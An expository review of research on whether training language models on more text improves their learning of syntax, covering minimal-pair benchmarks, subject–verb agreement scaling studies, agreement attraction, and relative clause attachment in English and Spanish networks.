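# Does more text close the gaps in the syntax that language models learn?

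## How language models learn syntax from text, and how it is tested

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words in text. Given the start of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next; some models, such as BERT, predict a hidden word instead. These models are given no grammar, so they can learn syntax, the rules by which words combine into phrases and sentences, only from text that people have written.

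For much of the past 25 years, many researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, have assumed that examples of text are enough for a model to learn language, and that a model that gets something wrong needs more of them. There are good reasons to believe this for some rules of grammar. It is more doubtful for how people settle on one reading of an ambiguous sentence, because writers rarely spell out what readers have to work out for themselves.

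### How predicting words can teach grammar

Training needs only a body of text, or corpus, with no labels or explanations. Linzen and Baroni (2020), in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, give the example of a network that has received "the children went outside to". The network's internal settings, called weights, start out random. It computes the probability that each word in its vocabulary comes next. The training program compares these probabilities with the word the writer used, "play", and adjusts the weights slightly to make "play" more probable next time. It repeats this over millions or billions of words.

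An LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard language model before transformers, summarizes the text so far in a single list of numbers, which it updates after each word. A transformer, the design behind GPT, BERT and current large models, instead uses a mechanism called attention to draw directly on all the earlier words.

Language models learn grammar because it improves their predictions. After the words "The length of the forewings", another of Linzen and Baroni's examples, the verb should be "is", since the subject's head noun, "length", is singular. A network that simply follows the nearest noun will give "are" the higher probability, and training will then adjust its weights to make that error less likely. To predict well over many such sentences, a network must somehow keep track of which noun heads the subject. Linguists use the term "attractor" for a noun like "forewings"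 that comes between the head noun and the verb and can mislead a speaker or a model about number.

Such corrections are rare, however. In most English sentences the head of the subject is also the last noun before the verb, so the wrong rule "agree with the nearest noun" nearly always gives the right answer. These sentences also fit the correct rule, "agree with the head of the subject", so something other than the text must determine which rule a learner adopts. A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one generalisation when the data fit several.

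*Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen, 2019) shows how sentences can fit more than one syntactic rule, using an artificial English in which the verb comes last, as in "the man the apples eats". A clause without an object, such as "the man sleeps", fits both a rule that the subject is the nearest noun before the verb and a rule that it is the first noun of the clause. Only clauses with an object can show which rule is right. A learner that favours the nearest candidate regardless of sentence structure has a recency bias. More text can overcome this bias if it contains enough sentences in which the nearest noun is not the subject.

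### Surprisal

Researchers find out what a model has learned mainly by examining its probabilities, and they usually convert these into surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a word in its context:

surprisal(wᵢ) = −log₂ P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Here wᵢ is the word in question and w₁ … wᵢ₋₁ are the words before it. In an invented example, a model gives "laughs" a probability of 1 in 1,024 after "The author", and "laugh" a probability of 1 in 16,384. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰ and 16,384 is 2¹⁴, the surprisal of "laughs" is 10 bits and that of "laugh" is 14 bits. The 4-bit gap means that the model gives "laughs" 2⁴, or 16, times the probability of "laugh". A word with a probability of 1 has a surprisal of zero. The surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its words.

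Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, developed a theory of why some words are hard for people to process and showed that it is equivalent to Hale's (2001) theory, in which a word's difficulty is proportional to its surprisal. If this is right, a model's surprisal should also help predict where human readers slow down.

### Sentences with a right answer

Average surprisal over a large corpus is a poor measure of syntax. As Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, point out, most sentences are grammatically simple and the neighbouring words give most of the next word away, so a model scores well chiefly by learning which words keep company. They proposed a narrower test built on minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one detail so that one is grammatical and the other is not:

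- The author laughs.
- The author laugh.

The model passes if, after "The author", it gives "laughs" a higher probability than "laugh". For other rules, the test has to compare the probabilities of whole sentences. "No students have ever lived here" is grammatical and "Most students have ever lived here" is not, because "ever" depends on the negative word earlier in the sentence. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, and guessing would score 50%.

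The best-known collection of such pairs is the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (*BLiMP*), which Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) generated from templates written by linguists. It has 67 sets, or paradigms, of 1,000 pairs each, on topics ranging from agreement ("The cats annoy Tim" against "The cats annoys Tim") to the places from which a question word can move. Native speakers checked the labels on five sample pairs from each paradigm, and a paradigm stayed in only if most speakers agreed with the label on at least four.

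One objection to this whole method is that probability is a different thing from grammaticality. Noam Chomsky made the point in 1957 with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a sentence that nobody would expect and that is nonetheless well formed. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, answer it with a small model of how sentences come about. A writer has a message m in mind and expresses it either grammatically (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). The probability of a sentence s is then a sum over every message and both outcomes:

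P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

If errors are rare, with a small probability ε that barely depends on the message, then the log-probability of a grammatical sentence, log P(s), roughly equals the log-probability of its message, log P(m). The same sentence with a single error has a log-probability of roughly log P(m) + log ε, plus a constant. Subtracting one from the other cancels log P(m) and leaves only the penalty for the error. This justifies comparing such pairs.

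Comparing the probabilities a model gives to two sentences can be a misleading test of whether it has learned a grammatical rule. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "He went to the store herself" is not, but messages about a "he" are far more common than messages about a Cordelia. A model could therefore give the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability even if it has learned the rule. The comparison is fair only if the two sentences would express nearly the same message.

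In another criticism, which Hu and colleagues discuss, Evelina Leivada and colleagues argue that people can judge a sentence by itself, so if a model's probabilities reflected grammar, some cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. On Hu and colleagues' account, we should not expect such a cut-off, because a sentence's probability also depends on how likely people are to write about what it describes. "The moons emerge" is grammatical, but people on Earth seldom write about several moons. "The moon emerge" is ungrammatical, but it is one slip away from the ordinary sentence "The moon emerges". Ranking sentences by probability will therefore mix grammatical and ungrammatical ones. Asking the model directly whether a sentence is grammatical does not help much either, since its answer also depends on whether it has learned what "grammatical" means.

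That reply is a persuasive defence of the test, as long as errors are rare and the pairs match in meaning. It leaves open how closely a model that passes resembles a person who knows the language. Linguists still disagree about that. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) criticise those in the debate who dismiss language models merely because they are statistical and learn from strings of words. They also criticise treating the research of 2026 as the limit of what such models can teach linguists.

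### Sentences with two right answers

A different kind of test uses sentences with more than one correct reading. The standard example comes from the psycholinguist Eva Fernández (2003): "Andrew had dinner yesterday with the nephew of the teacher that was divorced." English grammar allows the relative clause "that was divorced" to describe either the nephew or the teacher. Linguists call the first reading high attachment, because "nephew" sits higher in the tree diagram of the sentence, and the second low attachment. Since neither reading is a mistake, a model can only be judged against the reading people tend to prefer, which varies with the language. English readers lean towards the teacher, while Spanish readers of the same sentences in translation lean towards the nephew.

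Researchers use number agreement to infer which noun a language model prefers to attach a relative clause to. In "the nephew of the teachers that was divorced", the singular "was" can only go with the nephew. In "the nephews of the teacher that was divorced", it can only go with the teacher. Davis and van Schijndel (2020), in *Recurrent Neural Network Language Models Always Learn English-Like Relative Clause Attachment*, measure the surprisal of "was" in each version and subtract the value for the teacher version from the value for the nephew version. A positive difference means that the model expected "was" more when it went with the teacher, which counts as a preference for low attachment. The method is indirect because it uses the model's expectation about the next word in place of a reader's decision about meaning.

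| | Minimal pair | Ambiguous sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Example | "The author laughs" / "The author laugh" | "the nephew of the teacher that was divorced" |
| What English allows | Only "The author laughs" | Both readings |
| What researchers compare | The probabilities of the two sentences, or of the two verbs | The surprisal of "was" when it fits only the nephew and when it fits only the teacher |
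| Standard | The grammatical rule | The reading that most people prefer |
| What a miss means | The model has the grammar wrong | The model differs from human readers |

A good score on an ambiguous sentence also needs more careful interpretation. In English, a model with only a recency bias would favour the teacher, the nearer noun, and so would match English readers without having learned anything about relative clauses.

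### The assumption that text is enough

Linguists distinguish production (speaking and writing) from comprehension (listening and reading). Training text is a record of production. Someone writing about a divorced nephew already knows who is divorced, but a reader has to resolve the ambiguity, and the text doesn't record the result.

Anyone who expects a model trained on text to interpret language as people do is therefore assuming that the text people produce, such as web pages, represents the biases they need to understand language. Davis and van Schijndel call this a tacit assumption of much work in NLP. It owes a lot to a way of thinking that began with much simpler programs.

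In 2001 researchers typically trained their systems on a million words or less, although hundreds of billions of words were already online. Banko and Brill (2001) wanted to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft, and they tested the effect of more text before trying cleverer methods. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, they trained four existing learning programs on larger and larger portions of a billion-word corpus to choose between words that people confuse, such as "principal" and "principle" or "then" and "than". Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in text and was still rising at a billion words. They suggested that the field reconsider how it divided time and money between developing algorithms and developing corpora.

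Banko and Brill's task was convenient because, as they acknowledged, "the correct answer is surface apparent" in well-edited text, so each "principle" on the page is an example of the correct choice. Their companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, also sorted the errors that one program still made after training on a billion words. They attributed 57% to sparse context, where a telling word was present but had never occurred in training, and thought that more text might fix these. Another 42% came from contexts where the clues available to the program were not enough to determine the answer, and for these "simply adding more data will not help". The programs looked only at words close to the gap and short phrases around it. A language model can use the whole sentence, so some of those errors may have come from the program's limitations rather than from a lack of information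 in the text.

Eight years later, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira turned the lesson into something like a research programme in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. All three worked at Google, which in 2006 had released word-sequence counts from a trillion words of unfiltered web pages, spelling mistakes included. They argued that the size of such a corpus outweighs its faults, that it "captures even very rare aspects of human behavior", and that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less.

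The same essay describes a limit to its own argument. The three wrote that speech recognition and machine translation had done so well because people transcribe and translate every day and leave a record of both the input and the output. Nobody routinely writes out the grammatical analysis of a sentence, so that task has no such record. Part of that analysis is choosing which noun a relative clause describes, and a corpus doesn't record the reader's choice.

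More text may not close every gap, because text gives clearer evidence for some rules than for others. Subject-verb agreement is visible in nearly every present-tense English sentence, so training on ordinary text keeps correcting a model that has the rule wrong. The attachment of a relative clause usually leaves no mark, since "the nephew of the teacher that was divorced" looks the same whichever person the writer meant. Davis and van Schijndel suggested that the biases a model would need are not in the text at all.

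Evidence on whether more text helps is easy to misread because the question can mean several things. One is whether grammatical accuracy rises with the amount of training text. Minimal pairs can settle that if the models being compared differ only in how much text they were trained on.

Closing the gaps can also mean that a model's preferences come closer to people's, which does not necessarily happen as its accuracy improves. Marvin and Linzen note that people also make agreement errors when an attractor comes between the subject and the verb, so a model with perfect accuracy would be unlike people in that respect. A model may also master every rule in BLiMP and still attach relative clauses where Spanish readers would not.

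When a model fails to learn a pattern, the text may lack the necessary information, or the model may have failed to learn from information that is there. To find out which, researchers can count how often the pattern occurs in the corpus, and they can train the same kind of network on artificial text in which it is plentiful. If the network then learns the pattern, its design is capable of learning it, and the ordinary text is the more likely cause of the gap. If the ordinary text already shows the pattern clearly and the network still misses it, the more likely cause is the network's inductive bias. A larger corpus may help a model learn a rule that it missed because the decisive sentences are rare. But more of the same kind of text is unlikely to change a preference that depends on the proportion of high to low attachments, because that proportion stays the same.

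## Subject–verb agreement in 125 networks trained on 2 to 80 million words

If more text helps with any rule of grammar, it should help with subject–verb agreement, because a larger corpus contains more of the rare sentences in which an attractor comes before the verb. *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models* (van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen, 2019) tested this expectation by training 125 LSTM language models that differed in size and training text. The goal was to find out whether the "unreasonable effectiveness" that Halevy and colleagues saw in massive datasets would extend to syntax.

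### Five network sizes, five corpus sizes, five samples

Van Schijndel and colleagues drew samples of 2, 10, 20, 40 and 80 million words, five of each size, from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with 103 million tokens. They trained five two-layer LSTMs on each of the 25 samples, one each with 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 units per layer. An LSTM summarizes the text so far as numbers held in its units, so a network with more units can carry more information from word to word.

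Five samples of each size show how much scores vary by chance, and an effect of corpus size must be distinguishable from that variation. This check was weak at 80 million tokens, because any two samples of that size drawn from 103 million share at least 57 million. The networks trained on these samples all learned from largely the same articles.

The test consisted of Marvin and Linzen's minimal pairs, with the original verbs replaced by "is/are", "was/were" and "has/have" so that even 2 million words of training text would include both forms of each verb.

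The study used Bayes factors to decide whether one group of networks was better than another. Here, a Bayes factor is the probability of the scores if the two groups differ in accuracy, divided by their probability if the groups don't differ. A factor of 10 counts as strong evidence of a difference, and a factor below 1 favours no difference.

| Change in training text | Bayes factor | Change in units per layer | Bayes factor |
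|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 million words | 5,508.8 | 100 to 200 | 768.5 |
| 10 to 20 million | 0.1 | 200 to 400 | 63.5 |
| 20 to 40 million | 12.9 | 400 to 800 | 0.2 |
| 40 to 80 million | 0.2 | 800 to 1,600 | 0.1 |

Larger networks did better up to 400 units, after which size stopped helping. The effect of more text is less clear. The fivefold increase from 2 to 10 million words helped a great deal, but of the three doublings that followed, only the second showed a gain. A slow gain partly hidden by noise seems likelier than learning that stops and starts in this way. One construction in the study supports this explanation. For long coordinated phrases, two of the three doublings show no gain on their own, yet comparing 10 million words directly with 80 million gives a factor above 90.

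### Which sentences improved

The averages hide large differences between constructions.

| Construction | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Verb beside its subject | "the author has books" | 95.6% at 2 million words, above 99% from 10 million |
| Prepositional phrase or subject relative clause in between | "the author next to the guards has books" | Rose consistently with text, and with size up to 400 units |
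| Verb inside an object relative clause | "the movies that the guard has are good" | Rose with text at every network size; larger networks helped up to about 80% |
| Verb after an object relative clause | "the movie that the guards like has drama" | Rose with text only in larger networks, up to about 80% |
| Object relative clause without "that" | "the movies the security guard has are good" | Levelled off around 70% |
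| Short coordination | "the authors laugh and have books" | No gain from 10 to 80 million words |
| Long coordination | "the authors know many different languages and have books" | Gained from 10 to 80 million words |
| Reflexive pronoun after a relative clause | "the manager that the architects like doubted himself" | 61% to 76% whatever the size or the text |

The networks had practically mastered the simplest form of subject–verb agreement, including which nouns are plural, after only 10 million words. Attractors made agreement harder, as expected, but the networks handled them better with more training text.

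The networks had unexpected difficulty with coordinated verbs, as in "The authors laugh and have books", where there is no attractor and the second verb is only two words from the first. Training on eight times as much text made no measurable difference. The networks did better when the second verb was further from the first, whereas language models of this kind often have trouble extending a short pattern to longer sentences. Van Schijndel and colleagues took this as evidence that the networks had not learned the abstract rule that both verbs agree with the subject, since the length of the first phrase is irrelevant to that rule.

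Reflexive pronouns must also agree in number, so "himself" has to match "manager", and "architects" is the attractor. The step from 2 to 10 million words seems to have helped (its Bayes factor is 18.3), so the claim that text made no difference is slightly too strong here. But any improvement was within a band of 15 percentage points, well below the scores for simple agreement.

The study also compared the LSTMs with two early transformers. GPT was trained on a billion words, about 12 times the largest LSTM corpus, and BERT on 3.3 billion, about 40 times. In seven of the ten subject–verb agreement conditions, neither did better than the LSTMs, and BERT trailed GPT in several conditions despite training on three times as much text.

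This comparison is rough, so it is weaker evidence against scaling than it looks. The transformer scores came from a separate report by Thomas Wolf, who kept the original verbs, some of them much rarer than "is" and "has". Wolf also checked which of two verbs the model ranked higher after the opening words, while the LSTM scores use the probability of the whole sentence, including the final full stop. The comparison disadvantaged BERT most, because BERT normally sees the words on both sides of a hidden word but here saw only those before the verb. Yoav Goldberg had reported much better results for BERT with both sides visible, but Van Schijndel and colleagues suspected that this made the task too easy, because a verb that ends the sentence can only belong to the main subject.

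### How much text would be enough?

Van Schijndel and colleagues then estimated how much text an LSTM would need to match people. They assumed that each doubling of the corpus removes the same share of the remaining errors. If that share is r, the number of doublings needed is

n = ln(target error / present error) / ln(1 − r)

and the amount of text needed is the present amount multiplied by 2ⁿ.

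Suppose a network gets 20% of pairs wrong after 40 million words, and people get 5% wrong. If each doubling of the text removes 10% of the errors, the network needs ln(0.25)/ln(0.9), or 13.2, doublings to match people, which is about 365 billion words. If each doubling removes 20%, it needs 6.2 doublings, or about 3 billion words. At 5%, it needs 27 doublings, or 5.5 quadrillion words, far more text than anyone has. A few percentage points in r therefore determine whether matching people is easy, hard or impossible.

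The networks did not improve steadily with more text, so the study estimated r from the improvement between 20 and 40 million words, the largest after the first step. This choice should underestimate the amount of text needed. Even so, every construction still short of human accuracy would need more than 10 billion tokens to reach it, and most would need trillions to reach 99.99% accuracy.

The forecasts in the appendix vary widely with the doubling used to estimate r. For long coordination, the forecast for human accuracy is 10 billion tokens if r comes from the doubling between 20 and 40 million words, and 20 quadrillion if it comes from the next doubling. For several constructions, the networks got worse between 10 and 20 million words, so that step yields no forecast. "Trillions" also understates most of the estimates for 99.99% accuracy. Nine constructions are estimated to need at least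 300 quadrillion tokens, while the other two, agreement across a prepositional phrase and across a subject relative clause, are estimated to need 700 billion.

The forecast is best treated as an argument about orders of magnitude. If each doubling of the training text cuts errors by a fixed share, each further gain in accuracy requires far more text than the last, whichever value of r is right.

### What happened with trillions of tokens

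Van Schijndel and colleagues called trillions of tokens an impractical amount, but training a language model now often uses tens of trillions, as Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. Developers train transformers on this text, so nobody has tested the forecast for LSTMs directly. Agreement scores for transformers can still show whether errors vanish at that scale.

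*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), a study of ways to explain what transformers compute, first tested how well each model handled subject–verb agreement. GPT-2 XL, trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, scored 94.1%. Llama 3.2, trained on trillions of tokens, scored 95.4% with 1 billion parameters and 95.6% with 3 billion.

GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, is close in size to the smaller Llama. The error rate fell from 5.9% for GPT-2 XL to 4.6% for that Llama, or by 22%. GPT-2 XL's 40 gigabytes of text is roughly 10 billion tokens, so Llama had at least 100 times as much, which is more than six doublings. Each doubling therefore removed less than 4% of the errors, a slower rate than any in the invented example. The calculation is crude because the two companies used different kinds of text and different versions of the transformer.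 Still, it gives no sign that a 1-billion-parameter model approaches 99.99% accuracy once it has trillions of tokens. BERT-base, with 110 million parameters and 3.3 billion words of training text, reached 96.9%, better than either Llama, probably because it can use the words after the verb.

In *Explain-then-Process* (2025), which studies whether explaining a grammar rule in the prompt improves a model's judgments, models score 98% to 100% on BLiMP's pairs with regular and irregular plurals. These pairs are easier because they have no attractor, and the LSTMs of 2019 had already passed 99% on such sentences after training on 10 million words.

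Linguists use nested clauses to test agreement because the reader must hold two subjects in mind at once, as in "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that accuracy declines sharply when a three-word phrase such as "near the cabinets" separates the inner subject from its verb. Even so, the larger of two language models outperformed people on almost all the nested structures. Both models improved significantly with eight worked examples in the prompt, so part of what looked like missing grammar was a failure to use, without help, what they had already learned.

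Training on trillions of tokens also helps little with a language that makes up only a small share of them. On *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), a collection of minimal pairs in many languages, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 77.1% on number agreement in Gothic and 78.4% on person agreement in Sanskrit. It scored 94.3% on person agreement in Latin, which has far more surviving text. The amount of text in a given language probably matters more for learning that language than the size of the whole corpus.

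On balance, the prediction of human-level accuracy has held up better than the pessimism that came with it. Large models now match or beat people on deliberately difficult sentences, and training on enough text to do so proved feasible. The prediction that perfect accuracy would take an enormous amount of text still looks right for small models. The Llama 3.2 models date from 2024 and are tiny by 2026 standards, so their scores can't show how the largest models perform. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that researchers almost take it for granted that language models write grammatical text. It adds that Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained on more than a trillion tokens, often failed at harder grammatical tasks, which may mean that such models rely on many specific patterns rather than a single general rule.

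### Building syntax into the network

The 2019 argument was also about efficiency. Children learn to make verbs agree from far less language than the billions or trillions of words in the forecast. Van Schijndel and colleagues concluded that networks might need built-in syntactic structure or explicit teaching about syntax to learn it from realistic amounts of text. That could still be true even if networks succeed with trillions of tokens.

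A year later, Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, compared the two routes directly. They trained four kinds of neural network, and a simple program that counts word sequences, on 1, 5, 14 and 42 million tokens of newspaper text. A standard LSTM and GPT-2 learned from plain sequences of words. The two networks that favoured structure were an LSTM whose design encourages it to group words into phrases and a recurrent neural network grammar, which learns to predict each sentence together with its tree diagram.

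Hu and colleagues scored several kinds of network on 34 sets of sentences covering many rules of syntax, and the kind of network made more difference than the amount of text. A network trained on syntax trees matched a plain word-sequence model trained on about 100 times as many tokens. When they trained GPT-2 on 14 or 42 million tokens, it did about as well as OpenAI's released version, which was trained on more than 100 times as much text. They point out, though, that their GPT-2 used the released model's list of word pieces, which contains some information from the larger corpus. With a vocabulary of whole words, its scores dropped sharply.

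The amount of text had little effect on most groups of rules except agreement, on which networks trained on only 1 million tokens did poorly. This fits the large gain between 2 and 10 million words in the 2019 study, since in both cases more text helped most when the networks had little to learn from.

Six years later, researchers can check whether the advantage of built-in structure lasts. In *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on text with labelled brackets inserted by a parser, a program that analyses sentences. "Cats chase mice" becomes "(S Cats (VP chase mice VP) S)", where S marks the sentence and VP the verb phrase. The transformers learn to predict both the brackets and the words.

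Brackets also lengthen the text, which gives the transformer more computation steps per sentence. To separate this effect from that of syntax, Wang and colleagues trained other models on text with meaningless "pause" tokens between the words.

The agreement scores come from three of the test sets that Hu and colleagues compiled in 2020. These sets require a model to satisfy several comparisons at once, so the percentages tend to be lower than accuracy on simple pairs.

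| Model | 500 million parameters, 0.8 billion tokens | 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 64.9% | 87.7% |
| Text with brackets | 75.4% | 86.0% |
| Text with doubled closing brackets | 75.4% | 80.7% |
| Text with one pause token after each word | 66.7% | 75.4% |
| Text with two pause tokens after each word | 64.9% | 82.5% |

With 0.8 billion tokens, brackets raised agreement accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Two variants that also forced some or all of the model's attention to follow the tree did better still, at 84.2%. With 100 billion tokens, the plain model was ahead. One would expect this pattern if brackets and more text supply the same knowledge, because brackets would then help most when text is scarce.

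The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The percentages match a test of 57 items, so the plain model's lead is one item over the model with brackets and four over the version with doubled closing brackets. The two columns also differ in the kind of text, because the smaller models learned from BBC News articles and the larger ones from educational web pages. Wang and colleagues warn that comparing the two settings does not isolate the effect of scale. On BLiMP as a whole, the advantage from brackets shrank from about 10 points at the smaller scale to about 2 at the larger.

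Another way to give a network a head start is to train it first on artificial sequences that have structure but no meaning. For example, a network can be trained on sequences that mix several kinds of brackets, where it learns to predict which ones must close. Earlier research had suggested that this "pre-pretraining" teaches networks about nested structure in general, which then helps them learn grammar. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the idea on transformers with 500 million to 7 billion parameters. In the main experiment, they trained each model on about a billion tokens of brackets and then on 21 billion tokens of ordinary text, using four mixtures of web pages, code and mathematics. For comparison, they trained some models with no warm-up and others with a warm-up on ordinary text.

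The bracket warm-up made the models slightly better at general tasks such as answering questions about a passage, but it had no consistent effect on grammar. On BLiMP's agreement pairs, the models without a warm-up scored between 76.1% and 89.5%. The bracket warm-up changed these scores by −2.6 to +8.1 points, raising them in seven comparisons and lowering them in five. The largest gain was for the model with the lowest baseline, and a warm-up on ordinary text raised that model's score by 7.1 points. Yamaguchi and colleagues concluded that the bracket warm-up teaches a model to retrieve information from earlier in a long text, which helps it read a passage but not judge a single sentence.

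In their baselines, increasing the model from 500 million to 3 billion parameters did not improve agreement when the text was held at 21 billion tokens. On a mixture made up mostly of web pages, accuracy was 88.3% at 500 million parameters, 86.8% at 1 billion and 86.2% at 3 billion, and it did not rise steadily with size on any of the four mixtures. These differences are small compared with the fluctuations during a single training run, so they don't show that larger models are worse. The LSTMs similarly did not improve beyond 400 units. Adding parameters without adding text seems to do little for subject–verb agreement.

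### Do the remaining errors look like people's?

All these scores count an error as a failure, which makes sense for a program that has to write correct English. Van Schijndel and colleagues chose a target of 99.99% for that reason, but noted that people's error rates approach 25% in some contexts. A psychologist modeling human language needs a model that makes the same mistakes as people.

People sometimes continue "The key to the cabinets" with "are", a well-documented error that psycholinguists call agreement attraction. They make more errors when the attractor, the noun between the subject and the verb, is plural and the subject is singular, as in "the key to the cabinets", than in the reverse case, "the keys to the cabinet". They also make more errors when the attractor is in a prepositional phrase than when it is in a relative clause. The attractor's position in the sentence's tree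 matters as well. People make more errors after "the helicopter for the flights over the canyon" than after "the helicopter for the flight over the canyons", although "canyons" is nearer to the verb. "Canyons" is one level further down the tree than "flights".

In *Subject-verb agreement with Seq2Seq transformers*, Wilson, Zhou and Frank (2023) tested whether more text or more parameters bring a model closer to these patterns. They trained 32 versions of T5, a transformer that turns one piece of text into another, to change past-tense sentences to the present, such as "The professor liked the dean" to "The professor likes the dean". Past-tense verbs like "liked" are the same for singular and plural subjects, so the model has to work out the number from the subject. None of the training examples had a noun between the subject and the verb, so the model could learn to make the verb agree either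 with its subject or with the noun just before it.

Thirteen of the 32 versions had the same number of parameters but were trained on different texts of 1 million to 1 billion words. Accuracy rose with the amount of text. The fitted trend implies that each tenfold increase cut the odds of an error by about 17%, or roughly 5% per doubling. But for models trained on simple English, such as speech to children or the simplified edition of Wikipedia, more text led to more errors when a singular subject had a plural noun right before the verb. Wilson and colleagues suggest that these models may have adapted too closely to short, simple sentences.

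The models' errors did not become steadily more human-like as accuracy rose. Most versions made more errors with plural attractors than with singular ones, as people do, but only two showed a clear difference between prepositional phrases and relative clauses in the human direction. On sentences built like the helicopter examples, all 32 tended toward the opposite of the human pattern, making more errors when the attractor was next to the verb. This recency bias remained even in models that had mostly learned the right rule.

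One weakness of the experiment is that its sentences were ambiguous. In "the student near the dean by the professors", the phrase "by the professors" could describe either the dean or the student, and the distance in the syntax tree depends on which it describes. Wilson and colleagues argue that this ambiguity should have blurred the result, not reversed it, and a preliminary check with the original helicopter sentences gave essentially the same result.

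Arehalli and Linzen (2024), in *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints*, compared LSTMs with people on six published psychology experiments. Like people, the networks made more errors with plural attractors than with singular ones. Attractors were also more likely to make both networks and people accept an ungrammatical sentence than stumble over a grammatical one. The networks did not reproduce the effect of distance in the syntax tree, or the effect of meaning that leads people to use a plural verb more often after a singular noun such as "gang" when they think of its members separately.

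Training the networks to also predict a grammatical label for each word made their errors more like people's in some experiments but not in others. GPT-2, trained on many billions of words, made fewer errors than the LSTMs, but its errors were no more like people's.

When Arehalli and Linzen trained the LSTMs on Wikipedia alone or on newspaper articles alone, the pattern of errors changed with both the size and the genre of the corpus. Differences between a network's errors and people's may therefore be due as much to the training text as to how the network works. Encyclopedia articles and news stories are not much like the language children hear, and Arehalli and Linzen recommend training such models on text closer to it.

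Research on newer transformers has found a closer match with people in some cases. Turk and Neu (2026), in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction*, studied nouns that have the same form in different grammatical roles, such as subject and object. These shared forms make attraction stronger for speakers of English, German and Russian, but not for speakers of Turkish. Surprisal and other measures from large language models reproduced the human results in English and German, showed no effect in Turkish, and only partly fitted the Russian results. In English, *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) found that transformers reliably predict human attraction when the attractor is in a prepositional phrase. The same models also produced some effects that, to the researchers' knowledge, no experiment has found in people.

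## Relative clause attachment in English and Spanish networks

An agreement error by a network is still an error when people make it too, but in relative clause attachment the only standard is human preference. English and Spanish readers have opposite preferences, so Davis and van Schijndel (2020) trained networks on both languages. A recency bias would look like the human preference in English but not in Spanish.

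The networks were LSTMs trained on about 80 million words of Wikipedia. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) had found in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* that networks of this kind reliably predict whether a distant verb is singular or plural in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian. They did so even in nonsense such as "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair sleep furiously", where meaning doesn't help, and in Italian they were nearly as accurate as people.

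### Inferring a preference from one verb

Davis and van Schijndel took their test sentences from psycholinguistic experiments, mainly Fernández's, and made one noun singular and the other plural so that "was" would agree with only one of them. Suppose a network gives "was" a probability of 1/16 after "the nephew of the teachers that" and 1/8 after "the nephews of the teacher that". The surprisal is 4 bits for high attachment and 3 bits for low attachment. The difference, high minus low, is +1 bit, so the pair counts as low attachment. If the two probabilities were swapped, the difference would be −1 bit and the pair would count as high attachment.

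The study averaged these differences over 40 sentence frames, with singular and plural nouns balanced, and tested whether the mean differed from zero.

### An artificial language with a known mixture

An LSTM's preference for low attachment means little if it can't learn high attachment, so Davis and van Schijndel first tested whether it could. They generated 120,000 sentences of a simple artificial language and trained networks on them. One sentence in ten contained a relative clause whose attachment was clear, and the researchers varied how many of these clauses attached high (van Schijndel 2021, *Language Statistics won't solve Language Processing*, a talk on the same work).

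The networks preferred high attachment in ambiguous sentences when at least 50% of the clauses attached high, and low attachment when 40% or fewer did. As few as 20 examples of high attachment were enough to teach a preference for it, so the ratio of high to low attachments mattered far more than the number of examples.

When the evidence was even, at 50%, the networks chose high attachment, whereas a strong recency bias would have led them to choose low attachment. A modest amount of contrary evidence therefore overcomes any bias an LSTM has toward the nearest noun, at least in a language this simple.

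### English: the right preference, even where it is ungrammatical

The English networks preferred low attachment, as English readers do. The mean difference was 0.66 on Fernández's own sentences and 0.77 on a larger set that added sentences from an earlier experiment by Manuel Carreiras and Charles Clifton. In bits, a difference of 0.77 means that the networks gave "was" about 1.7 times as much probability when it agreed with the nearer noun.

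Either the networks had learned something about English relative clauses or they were following the nearest noun. To separate the two, Davis and van Schijndel wrote sentences in which only the first noun is available:

- Everybody ignored the boy that the girls hated that was boring.
- Everybody ignored the boys that the girl hated that was boring.

The girls are inside the first relative clause, so "that was boring" can only describe the boy. That makes the first sentence grammatical and the second ungrammatical. A network that had learned how relative clauses attach would give "was" a much higher probability in the first sentence. The networks instead gave it a higher probability in the second, by a wider margin than before. The mean difference in surprisal was 1.15 bits, which made "was" about 2.2 times as probable when it agreed with the wrong noun.

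This failure differs from disagreeing with readers about an ambiguous sentence, because here English grammar determines the correct answer. People would do much better, though the study could only estimate by how much, because its human figure comes from an experiment by Tal Linzen and Brian Leonard on subject–verb agreement errors in other constructions.

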